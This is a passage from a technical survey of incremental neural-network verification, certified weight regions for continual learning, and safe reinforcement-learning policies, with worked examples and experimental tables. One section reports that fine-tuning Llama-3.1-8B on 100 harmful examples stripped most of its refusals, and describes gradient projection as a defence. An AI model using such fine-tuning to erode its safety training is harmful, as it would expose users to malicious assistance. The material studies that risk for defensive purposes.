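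In a second test, on an image classifier, branch reuse cut the average time from 74.8 to 24.3 seconds, and interval networks cut it further to 7.8 seconds. The paper reports only times for this test. The gains also shrank when Wei and Liu multiplied the size of the changes by up to five, as one would expect, since larger changes require wider intervals, which give looser bounds. In the prediction task, the front layers changed most, and uncertainty in early layers loosens the output bounds most.

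Verifiers have improved since 2021, so the running times in the table are mainly of historical interest. The ratios are also hard to apply to newer verifiers, because reuse saves less when a fresh check is already fast.

### Reusing the search tree

Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that lets a complete verifier reuse its earlier search. IVAN stores that search as a specification tree. The root is the whole problem, each fork is a split on one ReLU's phase, and the leaves are the subproblems that the verifier proved. The tree refers to ReLUs but not to weights, so it applies to any network with the same architecture.

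The simplest form of reuse starts the new check from the leaves of the old tree. In the example with four ReLUs described earlier, a fresh check needs nine calls to the bounding routine, one for each node, while starting from the leaves needs five. A tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so even if the new network needs exactly the same tree, this form of reuse alone saves slightly less than half of the calls.

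IVAN saves more by removing splits that turned out to be unhelpful:

1. For each split in the old tree, find how much the lower bound rose in each of the two resulting subproblems. The smaller of the two rises is the split's score.
2. Delete each split whose score is no more than a threshold θ. Keep the branch below it whose bound was closer to the parent's, join that branch to the parent, and discard the other.
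3. Start checking the new network from the leaves of this smaller tree.
4. If a leaf is inconclusive, split it further. To choose the ReLU, use the score α·H + (1 − α)·(H_obs − θ), where H is the verifier's usual estimate of how useful the split will be, H_obs is the average score that ReLU earned in the old run, and α sets the balance between them.

Deleting branches still leaves every input covered by some leaf, because each remaining split keeps both of its cases. Some leaves may now be too large to prove in one call, and step 4 deals with them. In the four-ReLU example, the pruned tree has three leaves, and three calls complete the proof.

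Ugare and colleagues verified five image classifiers, each with between 512 and 9,508 neurons, then changed their weights and verified them again, with and without IVAN. They changed the weights either by quantisation, which rounds them to 16-bit or 8-bit integers so that the network runs faster, or by adding uniform random noise of 2%, 5% or 10% to every weight. The table gives the speed-up over a fresh check, so a value below 1 means that reuse took longer.

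| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The quantisation figures compare total times on the problems that the fresh check solved within its time limit, while the noise figures are averages over 100 properties per network, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Still, reuse clearly saves less time as the weights change more. At 5% noise, most of the gain is gone. At 10% noise, reuse is slower than a fresh check on four of the five networks, because the verifier still has to work through old splits that no longer suit the new network. On the ACAS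 Xu networks, where the verifier splits the inputs instead of the ReLU phases, the speed-ups were 9.5× for 16-bit quantisation and 3.1× for 8-bit.

Most of the savings came from a few hard problems. The largest speed-up was for a single property on the fully connected MNIST network, which fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. Pruning had reduced its tree from 345 nodes to 28, and only the 14 leaves needed a call. On the same network, 83 of the 100 properties sped up by less than a factor of 1.2, because a small tree contains little to reuse. Choosing a better order of splits, by itself, beat reusing the whole tree in nine of the ten quantisation tests.

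When only the last layer changes, the paper proves how large a change the old tree can tolerate. Let s be the smallest margin by which the old proof succeeded, c the vector of coefficients in the output condition, and h the largest possible length of the vector of values entering the last layer. The old tree still proves the specification if the change in the last layer's weights, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is at most

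s / (‖c‖·h).

In the small network, s is 0.2 and both c and h have length 1, so v can rise by 0.2, from 0.8 to 1, which is exactly the true limit. Ugare and colleagues use the result to predict how many calls IVAN will need, but if the weight change is within the limit, the specification holds and those calls are unnecessary. Checking this requires only the size of the change.

A verifier used during training also has to reject unsafe updates quickly. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Olive, a tool that also starts from the old splits but first tries the subproblems most likely to contain a violation. They report that Olive clearly beats IVAN on problems that have a counterexample and matches it where the specification holds. In a small example on the project's web page, *Network and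 specification*, a fresh search needs six calls to find the violation and IVAN needs three. Olive finds it at once by starting with the leaf that came closest to a violation in the old network.

### Why learned conflicts do not carry over

IVAN discards the conclusions reached at the leaves and proves them again. Solvers for logic puzzles keep more of their earlier work by recording dead ends. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique to neural networks. When the verifier shows that no violation is possible under some combination of ReLU phases, it stores that combination as a conflict. In later queries, a logic solver uses the stored conflicts to skip the cases they exclude.

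By their lemma, this is sound when one query refines another, meaning that both concern the same network and the first query's input set and set of forbidden outputs lie inside those of the second. A conflict learned on the wider query then also holds for the narrower one. If some input broke the conflict in the narrower query, that input would also belong to the wider query, where it would put the same ReLUs in the same phases and produce the same forbidden output, contradicting the original finding.

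This argument fails when the weights change. The input still belongs to the input set, but it may put the ReLUs in different phases and produce a different output. In the original small network, "the ReLU is active" is a conflict because an active ReLU gives an output of at most 0.8. A verifier that kept this conflict after the weights changed to w = 1.2 and v = 0.9 would be unsound. It would skip the active case, find that the inactive case outputs zero, and declare the network safe, even though the output at x = 1 is 1.08.

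To reuse a conflict safely, the verifier would have to prove it again with the new weights. Elsaleh and colleagues store the full list of phase choices that led to each dead end, so proving every conflict again would mean bounding all the dead ends of the old search. This is close to what IVAN does when it starts from the old leaves.

The verifier can run a faster test if it has also kept the multipliers of a Farkas certificate, which were 0.8, 1 and 1 for the small network. Suppose the product w·v rises from 0.8 to 0.88. Combining the updated inequalities with the old multipliers gives −0.08x ≤ −0.2. This requires x to be at least 2.5, which is impossible, so the conflict still holds. If the product rises to 1.08, the result is −0.28x ≤ −0.2, which x = 1 satisfies, and the test correctly fails to confirm the conflict. The test takes only a little arithmetic per conflict, but it can miss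 conflicts that still hold, because it doesn't try other multipliers that might work.

On a fixed network, the savings are moderate. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation that leaves an MNIST image's label unchanged, which requires a series of queries on the same image. Conflict reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In a third task, finding a small set of pixels that is enough to determine a prediction, conflict reuse hardly reduced the size of the final sets.

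The largest speed-up, a factor of 1.92, came from queries generated while training a Lyapunov function for a simulated spacecraft. The average time over 491 queries fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The training loop alternated between updating a network and verifying it, but the verifier reused conflicts only within a round of verification, passing them from a query to the smaller pieces of its input set while the weights stayed the same. It carried no conflicts over to the next round, so the result doesn't show whether they remain valid after an update.

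### When stored proofs cost more than they save

Incomplete verifiers can reuse a different kind of result, called a template. A template is a box of values at an intermediate layer that the verifier has already proved lead only to safe outputs. If a later query's bounds at that layer fit inside the box, the query is proved and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies when this saves time.

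Their cost model assumes that every layer takes equally long. Let L be the number of layers, k the layer where the templates apply, and ρ the share of queries that fit inside a template. Each match saves the work on the last L − k layers. Against this stands an overhead c, as a fraction of the time for ordinary verification:

c = λm/r + ηm/(Lν).

Here m is the number of templates and r the number of queries. Making one template takes λ times as long as one ordinary query, comparing a query with one template takes time η, and each layer takes time ν. The speed-up is then

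1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

and reuse saves time only if ρ is greater than c·L/(L − k).

In the worst measured case, no queries matched and the speed-up was 0.86, which implies an overhead of about 16%. In a seven-layer network with that overhead, templates at layer 2 would save time if at least 23% of queries matched. Templates at layer 6 would not save time even if every query matched, because they would skip only one layer.

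The paper's tool, FastCert, applies this test before the main run. For each candidate layer it makes one, two or four templates, tries them on 200 sample queries, and estimates ρ. It keeps the layers that pass and runs the ordinary verifier if none do.

For each network, the experiments used 750,000 queries about ten images, with each query allowing arbitrary changes to a chosen set of pixels. Das and colleagues compared FastCert with an earlier strategy that always places one template at each of two fixed layers. On one of their two sets of queries, the fixed strategy gave speed-ups of 1.01 to 1.91 times where it helped, with the highest on a network where 87% of queries matched. It slowed verification by 1% on a convolutional network where 52.6% of queries matched, because the template layers came too late to save much, and by 6% to 14% where at most 3.5% matched. Where reuse was futile,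 FastCert reduced the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%.

Match rates depend heavily on how the network was trained. Networks trained to make certification easier generally had higher match rates than those with standard training. A template must allow both phases of every ReLU left undecided in any query it covers. If different queries leave different ReLUs undecided, the template has to be so wide that its output bounds prove nothing.

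All these queries were about fixed networks. After an update that changes the later layers, the verifier would have to prove the templates again, which is worthwhile if thousands of queries about the new network follow. During training there may be only a few queries per update, so r is small and λm/r becomes large.

FANC, which Ugare, Singh and Misailovic published in 2022, transfers templates from one network to approximate versions of it. Das and colleagues say that FANC transforms the templates so that they remain sound for the new network. Ugare and colleagues note that FANC handles only certain kinds of image change and works only with incomplete verifiers. Das and colleagues also mention an incremental form of randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier's majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. Its guarantee is probabilistic, so it would not meet the definition of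 a safety certificate used for the other methods.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification bounds how far apart the old and new networks' outputs can be on the same input. If that bound is smaller than the old network's slack, the new network is safe too. Ugare and colleagues name two tools of this kind, ReluDiff and its faster successor NeuroDiff, both from 2020.

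Suppose the small network moves from w = 1 and v = 0.8 to w = 1.1 and v = 0.85. Its output changes from 0.8x to 0.935x, a difference of 0.135x, which is at most 0.135. This is less than the slack of 0.2, so the new network meets its specification. This bound comes from tracking the two networks together, neuron by neuron. Bounding the two outputs separately and subtracting them would only place the difference between −0.8 and 0.935, a range too wide to show that the specification holds.

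During training, one full proof could support many updates. The verifier would compare each new network with the last one it fully proved, and would need another full proof only when the difference came close to the slack. ReluDiff searches by splitting the input set when its bounds are too loose. Ugare and colleagues suggest that IVAN could speed up this search when there are several updated networks to compare, but they do not test the combination.

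### From quantised networks to gradient steps

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN only on networks changed by quantisation or random noise, not by pruning or fine-tuning, so their experiments leave open whether the speed-ups apply to training. IVAN would still be sound there, because it proves every leaf again for whatever weights it receives.

A gradient step and quantisation change the weights by comparable amounts. If a network's weights lie between −1 and 1, uniform rounding to 8 bits moves each by at most about 0.004, and rounding to 16 bits by at most about 0.000015. The largest step in Wei and Liu's prediction task, 0.0005, falls between the two. Judging by size alone, the old tree should be about as useful after one gradient step as after quantisation.

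Rounding errors are roughly as likely to raise a neuron's sum as to lower it, so they partly cancel, whereas training moves the weights together in a direction chosen to change the output. Consider a neuron with 256 inputs, all equal to 1, and move each weight by an amount r. The sum typically changes by about 16r (the square root of 256, times r) if the signs are random, and by 256r if all the weights move the same way. Real gradients are less aligned than that, but a gradient step can still disturb the network considerably more than rounding of the same size, and may switch more ReLUs between active and inactive.

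Weight changes also accumulate over many training steps, whereas quantisation changes the weights only once. IVAN could replace its stored tree after every check, so that it only had to allow for the small change since the last one. This would require many more checks, though, and their total time over a training run might still be too long. It is also unclear whether the tree would stay compact after hundreds of rounds of pruning and further splitting, because Ugare and colleagues tested only a single update from each original network.

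The quantisation results are reasonable evidence that an old tree helps after one small training step, but weak evidence about longer training. Wei and Liu's results bear more directly on training, but they cover only 100 steps on a small network and an incomplete proof. A better test would be to save the weights at regular intervals during an ordinary training run, then verify each saved network with a complete verifier, once from scratch and once from the previous tree. Varying the interval would show how many steps the network can take before the old tree stops helping.

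## Experiments with certified weight regions in classifiers and language-model heads

Re-checking a network after every update takes time, even when the verifier reuses earlier work. A certified weight region moves most of that work to the start, but the network may have to leave the region to learn something new. Experiments therefore need to measure learning as well as safety.

### Safe weight sets for Bayesian networks

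A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) bound the probability that a network drawn from this distribution meets a specification for every input in a set. This equals the total probability of all safe weights. The set of safe weights is generally too complicated to compute, but adding the probabilities of non-overlapping boxes inside it gives a lower bound.

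For the small network f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x), suppose w and v vary independently and normally around 1 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A box that lets w move by up to 0.118 and v by up to 0.094 is safe, because 1.118 × 0.894 is just under 1. The box contains about 92% of the probability, which is a lower bound on the probability of safety. The true value is about 99.9%, because the box leaves out many safe networks. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) also uses boxes in which every network is unsafe, which give an upper bound in the same way.

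These bounds apply to a distribution that training has already produced. Protecting a certificate during further training requires keeping the weights inside a safe box at every step.

### Nested boxes in continual learning

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, used weight boxes to limit forgetting. Their algorithm, InterContiNet, gives each task a box that lies inside the boxes of all earlier tasks. If every network in the first box reaches some minimum accuracy on the first task, later training cannot push accuracy below that minimum. Training on each task has two phases:

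1. Train the centre of the box like an ordinary network, keeping it inside the previous box.
2. Fix the centre and start with the widest box that fits inside the previous one. Shrink it until the worst-case accuracy on the new task, bounded by interval arithmetic, reaches a chosen fraction of the centre's accuracy.

The fraction controls how much room later tasks have. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. A fraction of 95% then guarantees about 90.5% accuracy on that task for the rest of training, but the box shrinks quickly. A fraction of 5% guarantees less than 5% accuracy, yet first-task accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. The guarantee describes the worst weights in the box, and training seldom ends up near them.

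Wołczyk and colleagues tested three standard settings. In the task-incremental setting, the network receives a task label with each image, so it only chooses between that task's two classes. In the domain-incremental setting, it sorts every image into the same two classes without a task label. In the class-incremental setting, it chooses among all ten classes. The table gives average accuracy after five MNIST tasks. Learning without Forgetting is a common method that penalises changes in a network's outputs instead of its weights.

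| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Training on all data at once | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

On CIFAR-10 with a larger convolutional network, InterContiNet reached 72.6% accuracy in the task-incremental setting, compared with 93.0% for Learning without Forgetting. In the class-incremental setting, InterContiNet scored slightly higher, at 19.1%, but neither method had learned much.

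InterContiNet bounds worst-case accuracy only on the training images, not on new ones. It estimates this accuracy from running averages over recent batches, so guaranteeing it even for the training set would require a full pass through the data. The method also excludes batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using running statistics, because nobody can predict how those statistics will change.

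### Repairing certificates between epochs

Pham and Sun don't fix a weight region in advance. They keep a certificate for each property, made up of an interval for every neuron, and try to restore it when training breaks it:

1. Sample up to ten inputs from the set each property covers, label them with the old network, and add them to the new data.
2. Train for one epoch (a pass through the data), with a penalty when a neuron's value leaves its certified interval.
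3. Check each certificate layer by layer. If one fails, run the verifier on that property again.
4. If the verifier also fails, adjust the biases to bring the neurons back inside their intervals. Drop the certificate if this is impossible.

A bias shifts a neuron's range without narrowing it. If w in the small network rises to 1.2, the hidden value has a range of width 1.2, and no bias can fit that range into a certified interval of width 1. Pham and Sun therefore widen the intervals where the property allows. Only one ACAS Xu network needed this step. No bias could fix any of its five outputs, but the property required only that the first output stay below one of the others. After the method widened the intervals of two outputs, it found suitable biases, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%.

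All 102 properties in the four main experiments survived. The sampled inputs seem to be the main reason, since they preserved 101 properties without the penalty or the repair step. The verifier was still needed to establish that the properties held.

This guarantee applies only to the network after each epoch's check, so the networks produced within an epoch have no certificate. It also protects only the listed properties. In one experiment, Pham and Sun trained an MNIST network on two digits at a time. All 25 certificates for images of 0 and 1 survived four rounds of retraining, but accuracy across all ten digits fell to 34.2%. The final network misclassified every image of the digits 2 to 7. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised overall accuracy to 89.5%, and the certificates again survived.

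### Finding the largest safe box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues return to regions fixed in advance, and treat the choice of region as an optimisation problem. They call such a region a locally invariant domain (LID). Let φ(θ, x, y) be a score for how badly a network with weights θ does on an example x with label y, and let δ be the highest acceptable average score. A LID is a connected set T of weights that contains the current weights and satisfies

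E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over the old task's data distribution. In the experiments φ is one minus accuracy, so δ = 0.1 means accuracy of at least 90%.

If the current weights comply, they form a LID by themselves, but one that allows no learning. The paper looks for the LID with the greatest volume because a region that contains another allows at least as good a result on any new task. This argument doesn't apply when neither region contains the other, because the larger one's extra volume may lie in directions that the new task doesn't need.

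Searching over all shapes is intractable, so the method searches over boxes, replaces the data distribution with a sample, and uses IBP over weights to bound the score. It balances size against safety with a Lagrangian:

L = size of the box + λ·(δ − IBP bound on the average score).

The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as a price for exceeding the limit. The primal-dual algorithm adjusts the box and the price in turn:

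1. Start with a box that contains the current weights.
2. Compute the worst score that any weights in the box could give each example, and average these scores.
3. Raise λ if the average exceeds δ, and lower it if there is slack.
4. Move the sides of the box in the direction that increases L, keeping the current weights inside.
5. Repeat, saving the box at regular intervals.
6. Run IBP once more on each saved box to certify the accuracy it guarantees.

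Accuracy jumps when a prediction changes and is flat elsewhere, so it gives the optimiser no gradient. Steps 2 to 4 therefore use the probability assigned to the correct class, and step 6 uses true accuracy. The final certificate is necessary because the optimiser may stop at a box that slightly violates the limit.

In the small network, a box centred on w = 1 and v = 0.8 with half-widths a and b has area 4ab, and it is safe when (1 + a)(0.8 + b) ≤ 1. The largest safe box has b = 0.8a, so (1 + a)² = 1.25, which makes a about 0.118 and b about 0.094. The multiplier there is about 0.42, so raising the output limit by 0.01 would add about 0.004 to the area. The largest box has only 1% more area than the earlier one with equal half-widths.

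Volume is a poor measure of how useful a box is if the box need not be centred. Lowering w or v never pushes the output above 1, so the box's lower bounds can decrease without limit and its area has no maximum. The extra area doesn't help with a task that needs a higher output.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran into a similar problem. In one example, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that gave the best accuracy on the second task appeared early. They suggest that the optimiser widens the intervals of weights with little effect on the output and leaves the decisive weights nearly frozen. They address this by stopping early and keeping several saved boxes.

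### Training inside the box

With several saved boxes, the training code can project the weights onto each one by clipping and keep either the nearest result or the one with the lowest loss on the current batch. Doing this after every step keeps the weights in a certified box throughout training, whatever the data or optimiser, so the guarantee would also suit a network that learns while in use.

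For a sequence of tasks, the method computes a box of weights for each task and trains inside the intersection of these boxes. Suppose training moves the small network to w = 1.05 and v = 0.85, and a second specification then requires an output of at least 0.8 at x = 1. Every network with w between 1.00 and 1.10 and v between 0.80 and 0.90 meets this requirement. The first box caps v at 0.894, so later training must keep w between 1.00 and 1.10 and v between 0.80 and 0.894.

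The intersection contains the current weights as long as they meet the new specification, but it can only shrink as tasks accumulate. If a replay buffer stores examples from earlier tasks, the method can use them to compute a new box around the current weights, with a separate limit for each task. This box may extend beyond the old intersection. In the experiments, the method computed a new box when accuracy on the new task fell short of a target, drawing 200 stored examples from each earlier task each time.

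### From a sample to new data

The definition of a LID concerns an average over all possible data, but the computation uses only N examples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference. If the examples are independent and each score lies between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the sample average by more than

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

with probability at most β. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(2.996/2,000), or about 0.039. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the worst-case error on the sample must therefore be at most 6.1%. The margin is about 0.012 with 10,000 examples and 0.087 with 200.

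For a fixed box, IBP gives each example one number that is at least as bad as the score of any network in the box. The true average of these numbers is an upper bound for every network in the box, so Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to these numbers instead of separately to each of the infinitely many networks.

This works only if the box is fixed before anyone draws the examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for evaluation data held out from training, but their pseudocode uses the same dataset to train the network and to compute its box. Suppose a network memorises 1,000 examples labelled by coin flips. It scores 100% on them, and so does every network in a small enough box around it. Subtracting the margin would give a guaranteed accuracy of 96.1%, but the true accuracy on new examples is 50%.

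The worst-case error measured on held-out data can be too low if the same data were used to shape the box. Suppose a linear two-class classifier makes no errors and uses 1,000 rare features, each present in a random 0.1% of inputs. About 368 of these features never appear in a sample of 1,000 inputs. Their weights have no effect on the sample, so an optimiser that maximises the box's volume will give them very wide intervals. About 31% of new inputs contain at least one of these missing features. Some choice of very large weights within the intervals misclassifies at least half of those inputs, or about 15% of all inputs, even though the worst-case error on the sample was zero.

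The guarantee needs data that played no part in choosing the region. A sound procedure would train on one set, compute the boxes on a second, and certify them on a third. If training can later choose among K saved boxes, all K certificates must hold simultaneously, which means replacing β with β/K. With ten boxes and 1,000 examples, the margin rises from 0.039 to 0.051, which seems a modest increase. If the data are reused, the computed bounds are still valid for the sample, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer extends them to new data. For small networks with thousands of training images, the resulting error may well be slight, but this would have to be measured.

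### Results on image classifiers

Split-MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks, each with one odd and one even digit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assigned the digits to tasks at random in each of 100 runs. Their network had two small convolutional layers and a dense layer, and all of its weights could change within the box.

In the task-incremental setting, all the continual-learning methods learned new tasks and retained old ones. In the other two settings, average accuracy declined as tasks accumulated. The LID method was competitive with Elastic Weight Consolidation and Learning without Forgetting, and it retained the first task better in the domain-incremental setting. It also provided a lower bound on accuracy, which those two methods lack.

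InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse in these runs, leaving little room to learn. The LID paper attributes this to numerical instability and notes that the learning rates in InterContiNet's own appendix range from 10^(−20) to 10^3. The comparison needs some caution, since a method this sensitive to its settings may do worse when other researchers run it. Wołczyk and colleagues found that InterContiNet could still learn new tasks after a sequence of 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

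Replay helped the LID method considerably. With 15,000 stored examples, LID outperformed A-GEM, an established replay method, in the class-incremental setting. However, 15,000 examples is a quarter of MNIST's training set, so this result provides little evidence about cases where most of the old data are unavailable.

For Split-CIFAR10, the researchers trained all of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the first task, then updated only the final classification layer on later tasks. The certified region therefore covered a small part of the network, which avoided the loose bounds that come with depth. Over 15 runs, the method was consistently more accurate than the baselines in the domain-incremental setting, although its guaranteed minimum accuracy was below the baselines' measured accuracy. Class-incremental learning remained very hard for every method.

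The paper's main text describes this experiment as using a single linear layer at the end and random class pairs, but the appendix describes a multilayer classifier and hand-picked pairs such as cat and truck. The difference affects how tight the bounds are.

Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43.2 seconds with the LID method, 70.1 with InterContiNet and 16.1 with ordinary gradient descent. Computing the box took 12.9 of the 27.1 seconds that LID added over gradient descent. That is less than half, although the paper attributes most of the extra time to this step, so training inside the box must also have been slower.

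### Choosing directions with data from the next task

A box of limited size is more useful if it extends in the directions the weights must move to learn the next task. In the small network, the largest centred box excludes the safe update to w = 1.2. Freezing v at 0.8 allows a box that includes this update, even though that box has zero area.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues apply this idea by freezing some of the weights before they optimise the box. Without information about the next task, they freeze the weights that matter most to the old one. If they have a lookahead buffer, a small set of examples from the next task, they can estimate which weights that task needs and leave them unfrozen.

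They tested both versions on two class-incremental MNIST tasks, with 15 runs per setting. The table gives accuracy on the second task when they measured importance with synaptic intelligence, which scores each weight based on how much it contributes to learning.

| Weights frozen | Data used to choose them | Second-task accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.20 |
| 5% | Old task | 0.39 ± 0.24 |
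| 50% | Old task | 0.14 ± 0.11 |
| 50% | Next task | 0.37 ± 0.22 |
| 82.5% | Next task | 0.73 ± 0.18 |
| 95% | Next task | 0.07 ± 0.14 |

Lookahead data raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.73, so the shape of the region matters. The best result depended on freezing a quite specific share of the weights, and results varied widely between runs. A second measure of importance, based on Fisher information, gave almost the same best result, 0.73 ± 0.15.

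Unrepresentative lookahead data would make learning harder but cannot make the region unsafe, because the examples only influence the region's shape and the certificate still comes from the old task. The approach suits planned updates, such as adding a known language to a classifier. A system that learns from an unpredictable stream would usually have no lookahead examples.

### Classification heads on language-model embeddings

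An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a classification head turns those numbers into a label. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used frozen embedding models from OpenAI, Mistral, Together, Alibaba and Voyage. For each model, they trained a linear head to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, computed a LID for the head's weights, and then updated the head on five other hate-speech datasets. The protected property was macro-accuracy on Jigsaw, which is the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful comments and so gives both classes equal weight.

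Clipping the weights to the LID sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset. In other cases, the result matched or beat the baseline, a Together embedding model whose head was updated with Elastic Weight Consolidation. The certificates often guaranteed the head would keep a substantial part of its original accuracy. The paper presents these results in plots, without a table of values.

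A second experiment started with a head trained to classify the sentiment of English text as negative, neutral or positive, and updated it on other languages. With three of the embedding models, accuracy on the new language was similar to that of an Elastic Weight Consolidation baseline and occasionally better. The certified minimum on the original task was again well above trivial. In both experiments, lookahead data helped or did no harm.

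For a linear head on frozen embeddings, IBP gives an exact bound for each text, because the input is known and each class has its own weights. The bound on average accuracy can still be loose, because IBP uses the worst-case weights for each text separately. Raising one weight may cause an error on one text and prevent an error on another, but the bound counts both errors.

The certified region covers only the head's weights, so the certificate does not extend to the whole language model. The embedding model, which does most of the computation, stays fixed, and fine-tuning it would change the embeddings and void the certificate. The certificate also guarantees only average accuracy on labelled comments, so the head can still misclassify individual comments, and nothing limits what a model might write. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that developers could one day use LIDs to let customers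 fine-tune a model without losing its safety training. The method applies in principle to networks of any size, but a useful region for a whole language model would need bounds that stay tight through dozens of layers, a problem these experiments avoided by certifying only the head.

### Projection without a certified region

Some methods for full language models also use projection but don't certify a region first. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) projects the gradient instead of the weights. At each step, the method computes one gradient for the new task and another from a single example in which the model refuses a request to bypass safety checks. If the two conflict, it removes from the task gradient the few directions that dominate the safety gradient.

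Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the share of malicious requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 1.5% to 95.5%. With gradient projection, the share was 1.9%. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model scored 84.7% with projection and 84.9% without it. Projection also kept Mistral-7B close to its original share, but that was already 23.6%, so the model still answered many malicious requests.

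Zhang and colleagues also prove that a step orthogonal to the safety gradient raises the safety loss by at most L_s/2 times the squared length of the step, where L_s limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move (its Lipschitz constant). The theorem takes L_s as given, so a numerical guarantee would need a valid upper limit on it throughout training. The method removes only directions estimated from one example, so part of the gradient for other safety-relevant requests may remain.

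In the small network, steps that don't change the output to first order can still add up. Suppose the specification requires an output of at least 0.8 at x = 1, which the original weights only just meet. The output there is w·v, and its gradient with respect to (w, v) is (v, w). Raising w by 10% and lowering v by 10% is a step orthogonal to this gradient, but it multiplies the output by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The first step already breaks the specification, and after 20 steps the output is about 0.65. Smaller steps would slow the drift but not remove it. Clipping the weights to a certified box prevents it, because the box's limits apply to the weights themselves and account for every interaction between them.

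Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use a softer restraint, a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values while the model is trained to refuse harmful requests. On VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, the method reduced the share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. The result comes from one training run, and the same language model judged the responses in training and testing.

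If the training code clipped each update direction to length G, a pull of strength λ toward the starting weights would keep the weights within a distance G/λ of them, as long as the learning rate was at most 1/λ. This would preserve a certificate only if a verifier could prove that every network within that distance is safe. For a model with three billion weights, interval bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove that.

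## Experiments with reinforcement-learning policies kept inside a safe region

Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, a reinforcement-learning policy influences its own inputs, because each action helps determine the next state. An update to the policy can therefore lead it into states that the old data barely cover, where a guarantee calculated from those data may not hold.

### How an update changes the data

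Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction in 99 runs out of 100. The right-hand corridor passes a stairwell, and the robot falls down it in half of the runs that go that way, or 0.5% of all runs. An update then makes the robot turn right in 99 runs out of 100 and changes nothing else, so it now falls in 49.5% of all runs. Only 1 in 100 of the old runs passes the stairwell, so a limit on average error over the old data would hardly restrict what the network does there.

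*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that trajectories (records of states and actions) from the old policy alone are not enough to calculate a new policy's reward or cost. One solution is to require safe behaviour in every state where a mistake is possible, so it doesn't matter which of those states the policy visits. Another is to keep the new policy close to an old one that is known to be safe, which limits how much the visited states can change.

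### SafeAdapt, step by step

SafeAdapt, which Anisimov and colleagues published in April 2026, covers every state where a mistake is possible. It protects safety on a source task while the policy learns a new one:

1. Label each pair of a state and an action. A pair is unsafe if the action has any chance of putting the agent in an unsafe state at the next step.
2. List every safety-critical state, meaning every state with at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions.
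3. Train a policy on the source task, and correct it until its most likely action is safe in every listed state.
4. Compute a box of weights, centred on this policy, in which interval bounds prove the same for every network. This step uses the LID algorithm.
5. Train on the new task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and clip every weight to the box after each step.

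The list in step 2 depends on the task, not the policy. An agent that starts in a safe state and chooses a safe action reaches another safe state. That state either has no unsafe actions or is on the list, so the next action is also safe, and the same holds for every later step of the run.

The correction in step 3 is needed because ordinary training concentrates on the states the policy visits. A policy can reach its goal every time and still be one that would select an unsafe action in some critical state off its usual route. Anisimov and colleagues therefore trained the source policy further on the list of safe actions before computing the box.

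The labels account for only the next step, so they can miss mistakes that take longer to do harm. For example, a car several steps from a wall may already be going too fast to stop, and just before the crash no action is safe. SafeAdapt's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every critical state has at least one safe action. To satisfy this assumption, an engineer would have to label a state as unsafe as soon as failure becomes unavoidable. For requirements that span several steps, Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking labels from a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs.

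### When the most likely action must be safe

Like accuracy, the choice of the most likely action gives the optimiser no gradient, so SafeAdapt uses the total probability of all the safe actions instead. Let a state have k safe actions with total probability p. If

p > k/(k + 1),

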